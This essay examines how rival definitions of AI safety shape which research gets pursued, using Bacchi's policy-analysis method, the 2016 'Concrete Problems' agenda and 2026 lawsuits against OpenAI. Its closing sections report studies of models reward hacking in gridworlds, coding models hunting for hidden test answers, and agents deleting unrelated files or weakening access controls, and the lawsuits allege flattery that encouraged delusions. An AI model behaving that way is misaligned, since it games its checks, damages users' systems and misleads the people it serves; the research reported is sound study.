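# How the framing of the AI safety problem steers which interventions get pursued

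## How to read a proposal for the problem it assumes

People who work in AI safety, the field that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, disagree about which harms it covers. Some study how to make a model do what its developer intends, and others study how a country should govern AI's effects on jobs, elections or war. The disagreement may matter in practice, because someone who thinks the danger comes from the model has reason to fund different work from someone who thinks it comes from the companies that sell the model.

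Students of public policy examine such disagreements by working out what problem each proposal assumes. Suppose a government offers training courses as its answer to unemployment. This implies that the jobless lack skills, even if no minister says so, because skill is what a course can change. Cutting interest rates or fining employers who turn away older applicants would each imply a different cause of unemployment.

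Carol Bacchi, a political scientist at the University of Adelaide, turned this observation into a method called "What's the Problem Represented to be?", or WPR, which first appeared in her 1999 book *Women, Policy and Politics*. Its premise is that a proposal to do something about a situation reveals what the proposer thinks has to change (Bacchi, 2016, *Problematizations in health policy*). A problem representation is the account of what is wrong that a proposal implies.

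### The questions

The method has six questions and a final step in which analysts ask the same questions of themselves. The right-hand column shows each question applied to the training courses.

| | What the analyst asks | The training courses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What problem does the proposal imply? | Jobless people lack skills. |
| 2 | What does the proposal take for granted? | Vacancies exist for anyone who qualifies, and a person's prospects depend on what that person can do. |
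| 3 | How did this way of representing the problem come about? | Some history of ministries, economists and earlier schemes made "skills" the usual way to talk about joblessness. |
| 4 | What does it leave unexamined, and could one think about the problem differently? | The number of jobs, the pay, and employers' choices about whom to hire. |
| 5 | What effects does it have? | A person without work becomes a trainee, with a trainee's duties. |
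| 6 | Where do people produce, spread and defend it, and how might others dispute or replace it? | Ministries and course providers defend it; economists who blame weak demand dispute it. |
| 7 | Do the analyst's own proposals stand up to the same questions? | An analyst who recommends public job creation has assumed that paid work is what the jobless need. |

The assumption in the last row has a real counterpart in Norwegian unemployment policy. In *Why does WPR start from “proposals”?*, Bacchi discusses S. M. Skjold's 2025 study of five policy documents from 2000 to 2023. Skjold found two dominant accounts of unemployment, one that attributed it to deficiencies in jobseekers and employers and another that treated it as a systemic problem calling for collaboration. Both made paid work the basis of active citizenship, and Skjold warned that the newer approach could crowd out options such as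 a basic minimum income. So a government can substantially redefine a problem without changing the underlying assumption.

Bacchi starts with proposals and works backwards to the problems they assume, because she is interested in how people are led to behave in certain ways. She takes this approach from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who studied madness through how societies regulated and confined the people they called mad, and how madness became a matter for medicine. The term "proposal" is fairly broad and includes statements of a desired goal. For example, the Council of the European Union wrote that citizens "should" take part in the energy transition. F. B. Celik, another researcher Bacchi discusses, inferred from the word "should" that the Council treated insufficient public participation as a problem.

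The method is most useful when people propose several competing remedies for the same harm. In *WPR and “intentionality”* and its companion entries, Bacchi returns to her early work on women's pay. Campaigners for equal pay for equal work imply that employers discriminate. Campaigners for "comparable worth", meaning equal pay for work of equal value, imply that society undervalues the jobs that women mostly do. A third group wants to raise women's wages by raising everyone's, and sees the problem as the exploitation of workers. All three are responding to the same pay gap, but a government that listened to only one group would write a quite different law depending on which group it was.

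Question 5 covers three kinds of effect, and an Australian policy that Bacchi analysed in 2016 has all three. Under compulsory income management, which began in Indigenous communities, the federal government steers part of people's welfare income away from things such as alcohol, cigarettes and gambling. The policy implies that the problem is how poor people spend their money.

- Discursive effects are limits on what people can readily think or say. Once spending is the problem, it becomes harder to raise the conditions in which people have so little to spend.
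- Subjectification effects concern how a policy casts people. This one casts recipients as members of "dysfunctional communities" who have to catch up with everybody else.
- Lived effects are the material ones. A household can no longer use its own money as it likes.

Bacchi's 2026 book adds a fourth kind, objectification, which concerns how things, as well as people, take shape through policy.

### How framing theory differs

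Researchers usually apply framing theory to people who are trying to get a point across, such as ministers, lobbyists and journalists competing to have their version of an issue accepted. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing a subject as making certain parts of it stand out in a way that favours a particular definition of the problem, diagnosis of its cause, moral judgement or remedy. Its example is American news coverage of foreign affairs during the cold war. Reporters picked out civil wars abroad as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned the rebels for atheistic aggression and endorsed American support for the other side.

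Framing can be unconscious, so intent does not cleanly separate it from problem representation. Entman allowed for this, and van Hulst, Metze and colleagues (2024), in *Discourse, framing and narrative*, likewise write of elements that speakers bring forward "strategically or tacitly". The difference is in what the analyst examines. Suppose the government wants colleges to run its training courses for the jobless and the opposition wants private firms to run them. A framing analyst can compare the two frames and ask which persuades more voters, while an analyst using WPR notices that both sides assume the jobless lack skills. Bacchi, in *Blending approaches?*, quotes a fellow researcher, Walsh, who calls such shared premises "background knowledges" and thinks attention to them is what most clearly separates WPR from frame analysis. To keep the two approaches distinct, Bacchi (2018), in *Comparing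 framing problem definition and WPR*, writes that she now resists using the word "frame" at all.

The border between the two traditions is not quite that firm. Entman also noticed a shared premise in the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War. Leading politicians argued over whether to go to war immediately or to try sanctions first, with war probably later, and hardly anyone proposed negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Journalists did not treat the missing option as news, so it won few supporters, and politicians felt no pressure to consider it. In the broad sense that covers both traditions, framing is presenting an issue so that some causes, harms and remedies stand out and others recede, whether or not anyone intends it.

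### An assumption is not a cause

A WPR analysis can show what a policy takes for granted, but it does not by itself prove that a framing caused anyone to adopt the policy. Suppose the minister chose training courses because the colleges had empty places, or because a party donor owned a training company. The analyst would still conclude that the courses represent the problem as the jobless lacking skills. Bacchi describes WPR as a markedly different task from explaining how issues reach the political agenda or why policies succeed or fail.

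A proposal can even come before the problem it is supposed to solve. The political scientist John Kingdon, whose work Bacchi discusses in the same article, held that policy proposals develop separately and are more or less held ready until a problem becomes available. On his account, the training company exists first, and its owners then find unemployment to attach it to. Anyone who works backwards from the resulting policy will find a problem representation, but it will be a by-product of selling the training. A similar caution applies to audiences in framing theory, where Entman warned that finding a frame in a text "does not guarantee" that it influences its readers.

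### Criticisms of the method

For questions of cause, the most important objection to WPR is that it ignores what people intend. Critics, many of them ethnographers who watch officials at work, complain that it leaves out the lobbyists, the policy makers and the staff who alter a policy as they carry it out. Bacchi replies that she studies how people become the kind of political actors they are, and that it assumes too much to treat them as already formed, with motives waiting to be discovered. She also denies that a problem representation comes before its implementation, since in her view the two take shape together. Her position is coherent, but it makes WPR hard to use for finding out whether a definition changed a decision, which requires separating what came before from what came after. Bacchi grants that questions remain about how particular actors influence policy, and these are hard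 to put off in AI, where a few companies and funders make many of the important decisions.

Another complaint is that the method takes problems apart and offers nothing in their place. The sociologist Bruno Latour wanted critics to bring people together around shared concerns rather than merely debunk, and the education researcher Glenn Savage has pointed out that policy makers must ultimately do something. Bacchi answers that reformers in a hurry may keep the premise that caused the harm, and that questioning it widens the choice of reforms. She cites Australian researchers on women's pay who reexamined the problem and turned their attention to how employers rank jobs.

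Rönnblom and Edwards (2025), in *A critical explanation of uses of Carol Bacchi’s WPR approach*, make a related criticism from within the tradition. They think WPR refuses any normative or political position, which conflicts with their feminism. Bacchi disagrees. She distinguishes holding broad values from prescribing reforms, and says that WPR does the former. As evidence she cites her list of close to 1,000 studies that use the method, and writes that every one expresses a commitment to some aim such as equality or less marginalisation. This refutes the charge that the method has no values, but it also suggests a weakness she does not dwell on, which is that analysts who share a politics may keep finding the same silences.

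Question 4 invites this, because every proposal leaves out countless things and the analyst chooses which to mention. Comparison offers some protection, and Bacchi recommends it, along with reading critical literature and working in groups. An omission means more if another body facing the same situation put the missing item at the centre of its plans.

Rönnblom and Edwards, who put WPR's citations at around 19,000, find that many people treat the method as a recipe. They set out to read a policy backwards but end up listing the problems that the document itself names. Others skip the final step, self-examination. In 2026, Bacchi found that two researchers had asked an AI assistant to apply six of her questions to a Chinese education policy but had left out this step, although their stated aim was to uncover their own assumptions. Some critics think self-examination leads to paralysis, since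 every assumption rests on another. Bacchi accepts that the work never finishes but denies that this is a reason not to start.

The final step is quite relevant to any study of framing. Someone who studies how definitions steer AI policy has already framed the problem as one of definitions, and will tend to overlook budgets, engineering and elections.

### What would count as evidence of steering

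Applying the method to AI requires a few more terms. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals or values that somebody intends for it, though authors disagree about which goals or values those should be and who should choose them. AI ethics is research on harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions, mostly in systems already in use. AI governance covers the laws, institutions, standards and agreements that shape how people build and use AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

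Suppose a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous medical advice. An alignment researcher might retrain the model. An AI ethics researcher might ask why the company offered the chatbot to teenagers and who answers for the harm, and a governance specialist might draft a rule on testing or liability. A reader can work back from each proposal to the problem it assumes. The first assumes a faulty model, the second an irresponsible deployment, and the third a gap in the law. Analysts have begun to read actual AI policy this way. Bacchi's *Governing AI* discusses one example, Pham and Davies's study of the European Union's rules.

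Showing that a framing steered the work requires evidence from outside the proposal. The simplest evidence is that an organisation changed its definition of safety, and its projects, hiring or tests later changed in the direction the new definition implies. That sequence alone is weak evidence, because both changes may have had another cause. If a laboratory drops discrimination from its definition in spring and closes its discrimination team in autumn, a new chief executive may have wanted both changes from the start.

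A better method is to compare two institutes that face the same models in the same year, with similar budgets but different definitions of safety. If their work differs as we would expect from their definitions, technical progress is a poor explanation, because both saw the same progress. But real institutes also differ in many other ways, such as whom they report to and whom they can hire. Experiments avoid this problem by giving randomly chosen groups the same facts in different words, but survey answers are weak evidence about how people set budgets or write statutes.

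Money, technical progress and political power could also explain any such evidence. If money steers the work, the work should follow grants and sales even where nobody has changed a definition. If technical progress does, a new capability should shift the work of many organizations at about the same time, however each defines safety. Political power is harder to separate from framing, because powerful people also write the definitions. Entman called the frame in a news story "the imprint of power", a trace of the people and interests that competed to control the story. A definition of AI safety may likewise bear traces of the officials and companies that competed to write it.

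These explanations don't always exclude a role for framing. A foundation may come to believe that the main danger is a model that escapes human control, and then pay for research on that danger. Researchers take up the topic because funding is available, but the foundation offers the funding because it has changed how it defines the problem. Its grants from before the change are the natural place to check whether it would have paid for the same research under its old definition.

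## Rival definitions of AI safety

A foundation that wants to fund AI safety research has to decide what counts as AI safety, and the field has no agreed answer. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue for one definition because they think it would do the most good. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, trace how the meaning of "safe" has widened but decline to say whether the change is for the better.

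### Any research that aims to reduce harm

According to the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. They call this the Safety Conception. It applies regardless of the size or date of the harm or the researcher's method, so it includes both a study of racial bias in hiring software and a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

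They expect many researchers to agree with it when asked. As evidence, they cite fairly general descriptions of the field from a 2016 research agenda that shaped its early technical work, a university research centre, the US AI Safety Institute and Wikipedia. They overstate how well these descriptions match the definition, since the agenda and the research centre mention only unintended behaviour, which leaves out people who use AI to do harm on purpose.

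The concept that people profess can differ from the one they apply. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe this difference with two terms from the philosopher Sally Haslanger. The "manifest" concept is the one people believe they are using, and the "operative" concept is the one that determines how they use a word. For example, if the editors of a restaurant guide believe they cover all good food but list only French restaurants, their manifest concept of good food includes every cuisine, while their operative concept includes only French food.

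Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that AI safety researchers have two habits that conflict with the broad definition. One is to restrict the field to catastrophes from future systems. The Wikipedia article defines AI safety broadly but adds that the field is "particularly concerned with existential risks", meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, introduces the subject with the fear that machines much more intelligent than us will pursue goals that conflict with ours. If the field covers only such catastrophes, it excludes bias, privacy and misinformation.

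People also tend to treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, whose practitioners identify hazards in an engineered system, estimate how likely each one is and recommend ways to reduce the risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that much technical work on AI safety fits this description. But they object to requiring these methods for work to count as AI safety, because some research that aims to reduce harm uses no engineering. Their examples include philosophical arguments about whether intelligent agents would tend to seek power, and proposals to license models based on how much computing power was used to train them.

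The evidence that researchers apply the catastrophic definition is weaker than it looks, because most of it comes from introductions and mission statements, which show how people say they define AI safety. The definition they use in practice would show up in decisions, such as which papers a conference accepts or which applicants a funder turns down. Counts of published research come closer to this kind of evidence.

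### Choosing a definition for its effects

Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not think current usage can settle what AI safety ought to mean. They practise "conceptual engineering", in which philosophers ask what people need a concept for and then choose or redesign the concept to meet that need. They want a definition of AI safety that explains why the research everyone already counts as AI safety belongs together, and that helps reduce the harm AI does.

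On the explanatory purpose, they point out that most technical work in the field consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection to catastrophe. A model that writes hate speech and one that explains how to make a bomb have the same underlying fault, which is that both learned from text containing such things. A definition that counts only one of these as AI safety hides their common cause. They argue that a definition even broader than theirs would have the opposite defect, because it would include research unrelated to harm, and it is hard to see what would then unite the field.

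On the practical purpose, they imagine three research communities:

- One ranks projects by how much harm each is likely to prevent.
- Another does the same but considers only catastrophic harm from future systems.
- Another considers every harm but only engineering methods.

Each community also uses its own standard to choose the experts who advise governments. The paper concludes that the unrestricted community would prevent the most harm, because the others automatically pass over some useful projects and people.

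This is close to true by construction, because a community that always picks the projects that prevent the most harm will do better than one that picks from a shorter list. The comparison doesn't show whether adopting the broad definition would produce such a community. People who agree that every harm counts might still fund whatever is fashionable, or spread their money thinly to avoid leaving anyone out. A narrower field might also be better at solving the one problem it works on.

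Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument about gatekeeping is more concrete. Two teams might run similar, equally good experiments on an existing model, with only one presenting its results as a lesson about more powerful future systems. If the field recognises only future catastrophes, only that team has done AI safety research. The researchers who add the claim about future systems will mostly be those who already accept the narrow definition. This would be a clear case of a definition steering research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not test for it, but one could do so by sending reviewers the same paper with two different introductions.

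One set of proposals would have researchers on social and catastrophic harms publish in the same venues, AI companies stop running separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and funders consider applications that never mention catastrophe. If we infer the problem from the proposed solutions, as Bacchi would, it is that researchers who ought to work together are divided. Someone who thought the main problem was that companies release models too quickly would propose quite different changes.

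### How the meaning of "safe" has widened

Fearnley and Habli, of the University of York, start from safety science, the engineering discipline behind safety standards in industries such as car making. Its dominant definition of safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. The definition includes the word "unacceptable" because engineers can rarely eliminate risk altogether. How much risk people should accept depends on the industry, the use and a value judgement.

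The definition also covers only harms to human health, property and the environment. Harm to health has mostly meant death and bodily injury, though it has long included severe psychological injury such as trauma. Safety researchers also study mental overload, as when a crowded cockpit display causes a pilot to miss something.

Fearnley and Habli use this definition as a baseline partly because many researchers see AI safety as a continuation of safety science, and partly because international standards already rely on it. They then argue that "safety", as people apply it to AI, has undergone "concept creep", a term the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced in 2016 for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. One of his examples is bullying, which in the 1970s meant intentional and repeated aggression by a child against a less powerful child. The word has since crept downwards to cover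 milder behaviour, such as a single unintentional act, and sideways to cover new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague at work or harassing somebody online.

According to Fearnley and Habli, the concept of AI safety has expanded to cover two new kinds of harm. The first is systemic injustice, meaning harm that works through the structure of a society, such as lending software that disadvantages a racial group or AI-generated propaganda that weakens democratic institutions. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, urged the UK government to adopt an "expansive" definition of AI safety, and its own list of harms included poor labour practices among those who help produce AI. The second is existential risk, which Fearnley and Habli count as a new kind of harm because it includes the fear that people will lose the ability to shape their own future, as well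 as the threat of death and injury.

The expansion to milder harms mainly concerns mental health. Researchers and regulators who once looked for trauma now also consider anxiety, loneliness and emotional dependence on a chatbot. The boundary of psychological harm is hard to draw, partly because current laws do not define it.

The two papers disagree about which way the field has moved. Harding and Kirk-Giannini see researchers who profess a broad aim but pursue a narrow part of it, whereas Fearnley and Habli see a word whose narrow meaning keeps broadening. Existential risk is the narrow core in Harding and Kirk-Giannini's account and a late addition in Fearnley and Habli's. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that the focus on catastrophe is as old as the phrase "AI safety", and they quote the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was influential in the field's early development. If they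 are right, existential risk did not creep into AI safety at all. Fearnley and Habli partly allow for this in a note explaining that they are also comparing safety in general with AI safety in particular. Some of what they call creep may therefore reflect two groups using the same word differently from the start.

Fearnley and Habli think the definition of AI safety has widened largely because of technical progress. AI systems adapt to their users, hold conversations and reach very large numbers of people, so they can do kinds of harm that older machines could not. For example, a chatbot can harm a lonely teenager through flattery, which a railway signal cannot do. To the extent that this is right, the technology changed the definition before the definition could influence anyone's work. But they also call the scope of safety "inherently political" and note that political actors sometimes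 broaden a concept to make an issue seem more serious. They do not try to measure how much each cause contributed.

### Costs and benefits of the wider meaning

Fearnley and Habli find two benefits in a wider meaning of "safety". Risk assessors are more likely to notice how harms interact, and where reducing one means accepting more of another. The wider meaning could also improve safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The British nuclear industry began using them more than sixty years ago. When "safe" can mean several things, a developer who writes a safety case has to state which harms it has considered and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable. But if nobody insists on a safety case, a vague word makes it easier for a company to say nothing about the harms it has ignored.

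The first problem they describe is quarrels within the field. Some researchers resent the inclusion of social justice, while others do not want to be associated with effective altruism or longtermism, the movements that have promoted work on existential risk. Effective altruists try to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future. Blurred boundaries also make it harder to decide who should prevent a harm and who should answer for it afterwards.

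Both papers also warn of "safetywashing", in which a company uses talk of safety to look better than it is, but they blame different definitions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry that a company could talk about future catastrophes while resisting effective regulation. Fearnley and Habli worry that once people stop distinguishing safety from other good qualities, a company can present a more capable model as a safer one. Since a company can do either, safetywashing is a poor reason to prefer one definition over another.

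Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether widening the definition is good or bad overall. If everything is a safety issue, they write, the concept may become "operationally meaningless", but the traditional definition may miss serious harms from advanced AI. They advise researchers and policy makers to say explicitly what they mean by safety. This is sensible, but it doesn't help a funder choose between two applicants who have both defined the term.

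### Can so broad a field set priorities?

Critics of the wider meaning think it leaves a field with no shared methods or priorities. John Tasioulas, who directed Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained in 2023 that an international declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti made a similar point by asking readers to imagine that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US agency that protects workers from physical harm, also had to prevent discrimination and retrain workers who had lost their jobs.

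Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that their definition still excludes a good deal. Research on who may legitimately hold power over AI, or on how AI could enable new forms of political representation, is not naturally about harm. Work on accountability may help reduce harm, but they think its main goal is justice for people an AI system has already harmed. They are content for researchers to share an aim but little else, including methods. Medicine is somewhat similar, since surgeons and epidemiologists have few techniques in common.

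Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that each project should compete on its merits as a way of reducing harm. Under their proposal, work on catastrophes would lose its automatic priority but would still come first if it had the most merit, though they suspect it does not.

This answers the charge that the definition includes everything, but most of the difficulty of setting priorities remains. To rank projects by merit, a funder might have to compare a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction with the certainty of discrimination against a million loan applicants. The definition doesn't include a way to weigh these harms, and people who now disagree about what counts as AI safety would probably disagree about the weights too. That might still be an improvement, because they would at least be arguing about the harms themselves.

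Albergotti's comparison is also more persuasive for government agencies than for research fields. An agency needs a limited remit so that its staff know what to do and the public knows whom to blame, while a research field can be broad with less risk. The broad definition is therefore easier to defend for a conference than for a regulator, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini want policy makers to use it too.

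### A chatbot that encourages delusions and suicide

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The main charge is that the company called its products safe when they were harmful, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Among other things, the states allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions and promoted, assisted with or failed to discourage suicide. They cite some models' tendency to flatter users and imitate human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates people to keep them engaged. OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

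Suppose the allegation is true. Both papers predate the suits, so the last column below is an inference from each definition.

| Definition of AI safety | Does the harm count? | Who would act, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing any harm from AI (Harding and Kirk-Giannini) | Yes, both the delusions and the suicides. | Researchers from any discipline. Psychiatrists might study users who became delusional, while engineers retrain the model to stop agreeing with them. |
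| Preventing catastrophes from future systems | Not by itself. | The company's product staff and child-protection agencies. Safety researchers would join in if they thought the same fault would be disastrous in a more powerful model. |
| Freedom from unacceptable risk to health, property and the environment (safety science) | Suicide does. Delusions do if they amount to severe psychological injury. | The company's safety engineers, who would estimate the risk, add safeguards and write a safety case. A regulator or outside assessor would judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable. |
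| Safety after concept creep (Fearnley and Habli) | Yes, along with milder distress and dependence. | Mental-health specialists as well as engineers, who would test a model's effect on users' wellbeing before release. |

The safety-science definition can separate harms that appear in the same allegation against a chatbot. Fearnley and Habli list a chatbot that worsens a user's mental illness as an example of downward creep, in which "safety" expands to cover less severe harms. A suicide counts even under the older definition, because death has always been a central concern of safety science. An engineer who kept to that definition could therefore work on the conversations that end in death and ignore those that leave a user anxious, although both may involve the same flattery.

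A product that causes a death is unsafe in this sense only if the risk was unacceptable, and the two sides disagree about whether it was. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that people should "accept some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers them. Bird said that the attorneys general refused to accept it. A safety engineer would ask both of them how many bad things they expect and how large the benefits are.

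The states did not need to choose among these definitions because they sued under consumer protection law, where the issue is whether a company misled its customers. The remedies they seek imply several different problems. Opsahl reports that Iowa faults OpenAI for lacking proper warnings and restrictions, especially for minors, which suggests that children have too much access and that their parents are poorly informed.

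Florida had already sued OpenAI in June. According to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, a case summary by the privacy group EPIC, the state asked the court to stop the company from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe. OpenAI could in principle comply with that request by no longer calling ChatGPT safe, without changing the chatbot.

The eight states suing OpenAI want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Safeguards would change the product, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count research on how to design them as AI safety. Penalties for past harm are closer to what they call justice, although the threat of penalties may also make a company more careful.

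These suits probably owe their form more to the available law and a recent success than to any definition of AI safety. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over harm to teenagers on social media, and Bernard and Hendrix note that many claims against OpenAI echo that case. The states also did not separate social harm from catastrophic harm. Their complaints cover AI agents that break into other companies' computers as well as chatbots that hurt children, and Fortune quotes a sentence in which Idaho lists lost loved ones, cyberattacks and "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" together. Idaho may have been following the evidence, or it may have widened the charge to make the case look more serious.

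## "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016): safety as preventing accidents

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out the research agenda that Harding and Kirk-Giannini later cited as a description of the field. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley and wrote for other researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data or from trial and error.

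"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is about accidents. It defines an accident as a case where a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only loosely, and the system built for that task produces harmful results the designer did not expect. It attributes accidents to a wrong objective, carelessness about how the system learns, or other mistakes in implementing machine learning. This definition excludes deliberate misuse and cases where a company knowingly sells a harmful product.

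### Five ways a cleaning robot can go wrong

Much of the agenda concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. Amodei and colleagues illustrate each of their five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

- Negative side effects: A robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but an office contains too many breakable things to list. The problem is to find a general way of discouraging needless disruption.
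- Reward hacking: If the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, it can switch off its camera. This satisfies the formula the designer wrote without getting the office clean.
- Scalable oversight: The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones. Asking everybody about every object would give the right answer and make the robot useless, so it has to learn from a few answers and some cheaper clues.
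- Safe exploration: The robot has to experiment to find better ways of mopping. It should not find out by experiment what happens when a wet mop goes into an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: A robot trained on factory floors may use chemicals that are too harsh for an office. It should recognise that its surroundings are unfamiliar and act more cautiously.

Amodei and colleagues sort these problems by where the design went wrong. Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective. Scalable oversight matters when the designer knows the right objective but checking it often is impractical. Unsafe exploration and distributional shift can cause harm even when the objective is right, because the system has not learned enough about the world.

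"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests experiments for each problem. For side effects, it proposes a simulated room where a system has to move a block and the vases are arranged differently each time, to test whether the system can learn to avoid the vases without being told to.

### Reading the agenda backwards

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes almost entirely algorithms and experiments. If we infer the problem from the proposed solutions, as Bacchi recommends, the problem is how people design learning systems, and the people who should act are machine-learning researchers.

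Amodei and colleagues argued that reward hacking has causes that recur in many systems, such as a robot's incomplete view of the room. They therefore rejected the explanation that a bad objective merely shows its designer was incompetent, which would suggest hiring or training better engineers. If the causes are general, the remedy can be general too, and finding it is a job for researchers.

Google's photo software once labelled people of colour as gorillas. In 2016, Amodei explained this as distributional shift: most of the people in the training data were white, and the software should have detected that the input was unfamiliar. An AI ethics researcher might instead ask why Google released the product without checking whom it worked for. Both explanations could be true, but the first leads to research on uncertainty and the second to rules about testing and release.

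"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" expresses strong support for work it leaves out, on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy. Near the end, it lists related problems with a one-line question for each. The fairness question is how to make sure that machine-learning systems don't discriminate, and the policy question is how to predict and respond to economic and social consequences. The list also includes transparency and the abuse of AI to attack people. The paper calls this research urgent and expects overlap with its own agenda. It also notes that public discussions often call the reduction of accident risk "AI safety", a usage that gives the name of the whole field to the part the paper addresses.

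*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* sets aside superintelligent machines because such scenarios tend to produce imprecise speculation. *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), which announced the agenda on Google's research blog, made the same complaint about earlier discussion. In an interview published as *Transcript* (Conn, 2016), Amodei called his disagreement with people who worry about superintelligence mostly tactical. He thought the same five problems, in a system more powerful than humans, could lead to the disasters that worried them. But he wanted problems he could test on existing systems, so that each experiment would inform the next.

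The approach won over some sceptics. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had publicly dismissed long-term worries, said that the right people were asking the right questions. Amodei thought sceptics had mainly objected to vagueness, and that they liked problems on which "you can actually sit down and write a paper". This suggests that the framing was chosen partly with its audience in mind. It also suggests that while the list steered research, the methods machine-learning researchers already had helped determine which problems went on it.

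### From a list of problems to a definition of the field

Sodhani (2018) called the agenda one of the most important pieces on AI safety, and *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) called it a "landmark" and repeated its five problems. Other organisations, including the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used a similar idea to define the whole field. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* describes AI safety as primarily technical research on avoiding unintended behaviour, and explicitly excludes legal, political and social research. In an overview for CSET, Tim Rudner and Helen Toner likewise leave out how to train the people who operate AI systems, although they think the question deserves substantial attention.

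CSET may not have taken this definition directly from the 2016 agenda. It credits the categories in its study of research clusters to a 2018 article by DeepMind researchers and to a list of fellowship topics from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research. By then, the idea of safety as technical work on unintended behaviour had several sources, including Open Philanthropy, which was offering to fund such work.

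The accident framing is also compatible with government action. In *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) told policymakers that modern machine learning is fragile and that its failures will do more harm as it enters hospitals, power plants and weapons. They also saw unreliable technology as the problem, but they asked policymakers rather than researchers to act on it.

Later technical agendas covered more than accidents, which other authors would separate from misuse and structural risk. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) still warned that postponing research would make accidents more likely, but its four areas also included detecting malicious use and applying machine learning to cybersecurity and policy decisions, according to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) repeats the 2016 problems, including the cleaning robot example,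 and then notes that *Unsolved Problems* defines safety more broadly.

### The five problems in 2026

In 2017, Jan Leike and colleagues released AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of nine small simulated worlds much like the toy tests the 2016 agenda had called for. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted these worlds into text and tested four language models in them. The models are no longer the most capable, but the results show that some of the 2016 problems remain more relevant than others.

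Every model scored close to the maximum on the test of safe exploration. Distributional shift was the hardest of the robustness tests. The maximum score was about 40, and the models averaged between −55 and −7. In a test of reward hacking, models were supposed to go round a circuit, but OpenAI's GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off a single square that gave reward.

Çağatan and Zhao had not told the models what the task was, so some of this may have been misunderstanding. When they told one of the other models to complete laps, its score on the intended task rose from −9 to 22, out of a maximum of roughly 45. They emphasise that it still did worse than a reasoning model without that instruction, but the missing instruction seems to explain much of the first model's failure. It explains less of what happened when they trained smaller models directly on the rewards, which widened the gap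 between the reward a model collected and how safely it behaved.

Reward hacking is also a practical problem for models that write software. Companies often train these models by rewarding code that passes automatic tests. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave such models hard programming problems after removing the answers from the environment. Nearly every model looked for the answers anyway, in places such as the project's history or files that might contain hidden tests. Gui thinks the models learned this habit in training environments that did leak the answers. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests for similar behaviour, but uses the term "reward hacking" only for exploits that target the reward or the measure of success.

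*Concrete Problems* illustrated side effects with a robot that knocks over a vase, and later work has studied them in coding agents. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) concerns agents that complete a harmless task but delete unrelated files or weaken access controls along the way. It calls this "harmful success" and warns that users may not notice the damage because the task succeeded.

The meaning of "scalable oversight" has changed since 2016. The original difficulty was the time and effort that oversight took, since any office worker can tell a phone from a sweet wrapper but nobody wants to answer that question all day. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) contrasts this with a 2022 definition by Bowman and colleagues, which concerns systems that may be better than us at the task. The newer meaning is now common. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety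 Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term for techniques that could let less capable systems oversee more capable ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) even cite the 2016 agenda for versions of the newer problem.

The older problem remains. *Comprehension Audits* reports finding no research on how people could oversee the large volumes of code and experiments that AI now produces, a question fairly close to the one Amodei and colleagues originally asked.

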